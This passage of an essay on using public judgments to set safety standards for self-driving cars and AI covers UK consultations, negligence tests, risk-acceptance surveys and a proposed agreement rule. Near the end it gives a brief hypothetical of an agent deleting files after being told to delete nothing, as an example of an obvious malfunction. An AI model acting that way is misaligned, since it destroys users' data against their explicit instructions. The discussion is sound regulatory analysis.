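The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains a draft of these principles. The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, not above it. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

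The act gives the public's judgment a small formal role. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the minister must consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and the cause of road safety, but can choose which ones. An earlier government consultation had found 56% of respondents in favour of a "competent and careful" standard and 39% against, but these figures don't estimate public opinion because people choose whether to answer a consultation. The department therefore went further than the act requires and commissioned six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more when they understood that careful and competent drivers are better than average. They also found the phrase "competent and careful" ambiguous.

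The workshops may have influenced the form of the standard more than the level of safety it requires. Participants described good driving by what drivers do, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by crash rates. Most respondents to a separate call for evidence did the same, and the draft consists mainly of principles about behaviour. One principle is that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which would count against a fleet that reduced total deaths but killed more pedestrians.

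One workshop participant and one respondent to the call for evidence suggested a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The department decided against it, partly because there would be too little data to test it. Suppose human drivers kill one person every 200 million miles. If a self-driving fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving N miles without a death would be

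e^(−N / 200 million).

This falls to 5% when N is about 600 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive that far without a death before its record was good evidence that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars in the United States had driven 56.7 million miles by January 2025. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes less data, and the department cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. But a minister authorising a new vehicle before it is in wide use has no such record.

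### The reasonable person

Negligence law asks for the care a reasonable person would take. Judges developed this test over centuries, so it has no commencement date, and it still covers most harm from AI in England. In a July 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, said that liability in England generally requires fault. The statement treats product liability as a limited exception that usually applies only to AI inside a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Stevens & Bolton point out that the statement isn't binding.

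A reasonable person may be more careful than a typical one. In an American case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can fall below reasonable care. In 1947, he suggested that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For the confirmation step in the earlier example, the burden is about 1,670 hours of users' time a year. At $60 an hour, that is about $100,000, or about $2,200 for each of the 45 losses prevented. Under Hand's test, a careful developer would add the step if the average loss were larger than that.

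Jurors don't have to reason this way, so it matters what they think "reasonable" means. Kevin Tobia tested this in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018). He asked lay people what was average, ideal or reasonable for quantities that come up in law, such as interest rates on loans, lawyers' fees and the number of weeks before a criminal trial. For the delay before a trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the reasonable. The reasonable amount fell between the other two in a range of legal settings, and the average and the ideal together predicted it better than either alone. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is common and what is good.

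His result for trial delays can be written as

reasonable = 0.3 × average + 0.7 × ideal.

Suppose people think that developers test a coding agent for 2 weeks on average and ideally should test for 12. With the same weights, 9 weeks would be reasonable. If developers cut their testing to 1 week and people noticed, the reasonable amount would fall to 8.7 weeks, although the danger to customers had not changed. The weights might be different for AI, but any weight on the average would create this problem. People may also have no idea how much testing developers do. A survey for a negligence court should therefore ask for the average and the ideal as well as the reasonable amount, and researchers should check the stated average against how much developers actually test.

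The reasonable person may also be a poor model for a company. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. A survey about what a careful engineer would do could understate the care jurors expect of the engineer's employer.

### How much safer than a human driver?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. By comparing the risks that equal shares of people accepted, they estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, the risk would have to be about a hundredth of the current level.

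People's opinion of their own driving may raise the level of safety they demand from self-driving cars. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88% of American participants placed themselves in the safer half of drivers, where only 50% can be. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three preregistered studies with 4,566 people. They found that overrating their own driving, together with a distrust of algorithms, made people unwilling to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe, and that both biases were hard to overcome.

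However, people can want a car that is safer than the average driver without overrating their own driving. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers each have a crash risk of 0.5 and the other 10, who drink or text at the wheel, each have a risk of 5.5. The average risk is 1, so 90% of the drivers are twice as safe as average, and a car that only matched the average would double their risk. The Department for Transport similarly explains that it chose careful and competent drivers as its benchmark because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted.

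People who overrate their own driving may reject a self-driving car that would make them safer. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers each have a risk of 0.5 and the other 10 each have a risk of 5.5, for a total of 100. A car with a risk of 1 would be less safe for the 90, so they reject it. The other 10 will also reject it if they think they are among the 90, even though the total risk would fall to 55 if only those 10 switched. A regulator that set the standard by what people say they would accept for themselves could therefore keep this car off the road.

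A survey question should match the decision it will inform. "How safe would a car have to be before you let it drive you?" is a good question for forecasting sales, and the answer depends on how well people think they drive. A licensing rule also affects pedestrians and passengers, who may not drive at all. To inform such a rule, researchers could tell respondents how the risk is distributed and ask which cars should be allowed on the road. They would still have to test whether people's views of their own driving influenced the answers.

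Researchers could use a similar approach for AI systems that have no driver to compare with. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) is a registered experiment with about 1,500 Americans on autonomous weapons and AI judges. Respondents first say whether they would accept an AI system that performs as well as the present human one. They then see improvements of 1%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, until they accept the system or reject it even at 100%. The experiment repeats this for performance, equal treatment and cost. Respondents know that the researchers will send a summary of the results to policymakers, which gives them some reason to answer seriously. The registration contains no results, but the design measures how much improvement people demand, which the surveys of blame do not.

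### The rules for frontier AI developers

Public judgment has a much smaller role in the rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The developers choose the thresholds, and the act as passed doesn't require them to consult the public.

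Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information about a model's effects on people. A developer could therefore run a survey as part of its risk assessment, but the code doesn't tie the limit of acceptable risk to the answers.

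Neither set of rules refers to an ordinary person's expectations or conduct, which a survey could help to describe. A developer could adopt a public judgment voluntarily, or legislators could write it into a new law. A court could also consider it after an accident, when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care.

### An illustrative procedure

Suppose a regulator wants to use public judgments and needs a rule for choosing them. The following rule is only an illustration, and no regulator uses it. The regulator adopts a judgment if it meets two conditions:

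- Agreement: at least 80% of respondents in every group sampled make the same judgment.
- Wording: no rewording that leaves the facts the same moves that share by more than 10 percentage points.

The numbers 80 and 10 are arbitrary, but if the regulator fixes them before seeing any results, it can't choose them to admit the judgments it likes. The procedure gives the following outcomes when applied to results from earlier experiments.

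| Judgment | Study | Agreement | Effect of wording | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless cars should ignore gender | Bigman and Gray | 97.9% and 92.6% | 5 points | Passes |
| Driverless cars should treat children and elderly people equally | Bigman and Gray | 77.3% and 61.1% | 16 points | Fails both conditions |
| A robot may divert the mine train | Chen and Xie | 71.1% and 61.8% | 9 points | Fails on agreement |
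| AI should not decide about launching nuclear weapons | Eriksson and colleagues | At least 90% | Not tested | Undecided |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | Dreksler and colleagues | 85% of the public, 68% of researchers | Not tested | Fails on agreement |
| Companies should not train on public data without consent | Loakman and Lin | 90% of the public, 64% of practitioners | Not tested | Fails on agreement |

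As before, the average rating limits how many people can have disagreed. If neutral answers count as disagreement, at most about 10% disagreed about nuclear weapons (0.31 / 3) and at most 20.3% about forcing an AI system beyond its safety parameters (0.61 / 3). The second limit guarantees only 79.7% agreement. Actual agreement could be much higher, but the regulator would need the individual ratings to know whether it reached 80%.

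Only the judgment about gender passes, and only provisionally, because the two wordings went to different samples, both from rich Western countries. The judgment also depends on offering equal treatment as an option, but removing that option changes the question rather than rewording it.

In the mine-train experiment, if the extra sentence about programming only reworded the case, the estimated shift of 9 points is within the limit. But the interval runs from about 3 to 15 points, so the true shift could easily exceed it. Small studies have this problem even when agreement is high. With 200 people per version and about 85% agreement, an observed shift of 4 points is compatible with a true shift anywhere from −3 to 11.

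Whether a judgment meets the agreement condition can depend on which groups are counted. The call for safeguards fails because AI researchers count as a group, so the people who would have to build the safeguards can block a judgment that 85% of the public shares. If only countries or regions counted as groups, AI researchers would be a small part of each, and the judgment would meet the condition in the United States. A regulator could reasonably leave AI researchers out when testing for agreement and consult them separately about feasibility.

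Sampling more groups also makes a judgment more likely to fail the agreement condition through sampling error alone. If 85% of people in every group hold a judgment, a sample of 200 from one group will show at least 80% agreement about 98% of the time. With ten groups, all ten samples will do so only about 80% of the time. If the true share is 82%, one sample passes about 80% of the time, but all ten pass only about 10% of the time. The regulator could correct for this by rejecting a judgment only when a group's result is clearly below 80%.

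Unstable answers raise the bar further. If people gave the opposite answer by accident 14% of the time, as in the earlier example of noise, the share who actually held a judgment would have to be

(0.80 − 0.14) / (1 − 2 × 0.14) ≈ 92%

for the survey to show 80%. Answers to clear-cut questions are much more stable than that, so this would mainly affect judgments that were already close to failing.

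The procedure also doesn't distinguish shared insights from shared prejudices. The regulator would still need constitutional limits, or a comparison with ethical theories like the one in collective reflective equilibrium, before adopting any of the results.

### When nobody disputes the judgments that pass

A more serious problem is that the procedure helps least with the questions on which regulators most need guidance. Hardly anyone advocates cars that sacrifice men to save women, and Germany's ethics commission had ruled out such distinctions before Bigman and Gray ran their survey. Questions that divide people, such as how long to test an agent or how many mistakes to tolerate, will usually fail the agreement condition.

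Before Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart asked how safe self-driving vehicles should be, offering three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport, all the respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to choose. Their shared view was too vague to use for licensing a vehicle, so the commissions recommended leaving the standard to the minister.

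The two conditions overlap, which makes this worse. When 97% of people share a judgment, the level of agreement varies little, so the judgment will usually survive rewording too. A judgment shared by 82% can easily fail because of how one sentence happens to be worded. The procedure therefore favours judgments that are close to unanimous.

Judgments that nobody disputes can still set a useful minimum, because people don't always act on them. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, 40% of professional software engineers said they would build software that evaded an emissions test, though presumably few of them would defend cheating on inspections as a general policy. A company racing a competitor to release an agent may likewise skip a precaution that its own staff think necessary. A binding minimum protects companies that take the precaution from being undercut by those that don't.

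The law already uses undisputed judgments. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, and explain that making the victim prove an undisputed defect would be unnecessarily burdensome. A survey could help identify obvious malfunctions in AI. If 95% of people in every country sampled said that an agent had obviously malfunctioned when it deleted files after being told to delete nothing, a court would have some reason to presume a defect, though the developer could still rebut the presumption. Even an unsurprising survey result could therefore spare the victim an expensive argument about how the agent works.

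Surveys can also find a minimum when people disagree about a question, if they ask for amounts. In an invented example, 100 people say how much a self-driving car must reduce deaths relative to a stated benchmark, such as careful human drivers, before a regulator should allow it.

| Smallest acceptable reduction in deaths | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | No reduction is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
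| Number of people | 8 | 12 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

No single answer has more than 25 supporters, so people asked to pick the right standard would not come close to agreeing. But 80 people want a reduction of at least 25%, so a 25% requirement meets the agreement condition as a minimum. It would satisfy only the 45 people who want a reduction of 25% or less. To satisfy at least 80, the regulator would have to require a 75% reduction, which would satisfy 82.

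Between 25% and 75%, the public does not agree, and the regulator has to decide on other grounds, such as how many people would die because of a delay. The survey still narrows the range, which a yes-or-no question about a single standard would not have done. The minimum also depends on the 10 people who would reject any self-driving car. Without them, 70 of the remaining 90 people (78%) would want at least 25%, and the minimum would drop to 10%. The regulator has to decide in advance whether such people are asking for a stricter standard or opposing the technology altogether.

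Amounts are probably more sensitive to wording than yes-or-no judgments. Respondents who start with a 1% improvement and work upwards, as in Chan and Kurtis's design, may settle on a smaller improvement than people who start at 100% and work down. To apply the wording condition, researchers would have to try both directions. If 80% want a reduction of at least 25% when the numbers rise and 93% do when they fall, the 13-point difference exceeds the 10-point limit by 3 points. The 25% minimum would then fail, although a large majority supports it either way. For a minimum, it would make more sense to drop the 10-point limit and require at least 80% support under every wording, since extra support under one wording is no reason to protect people less.
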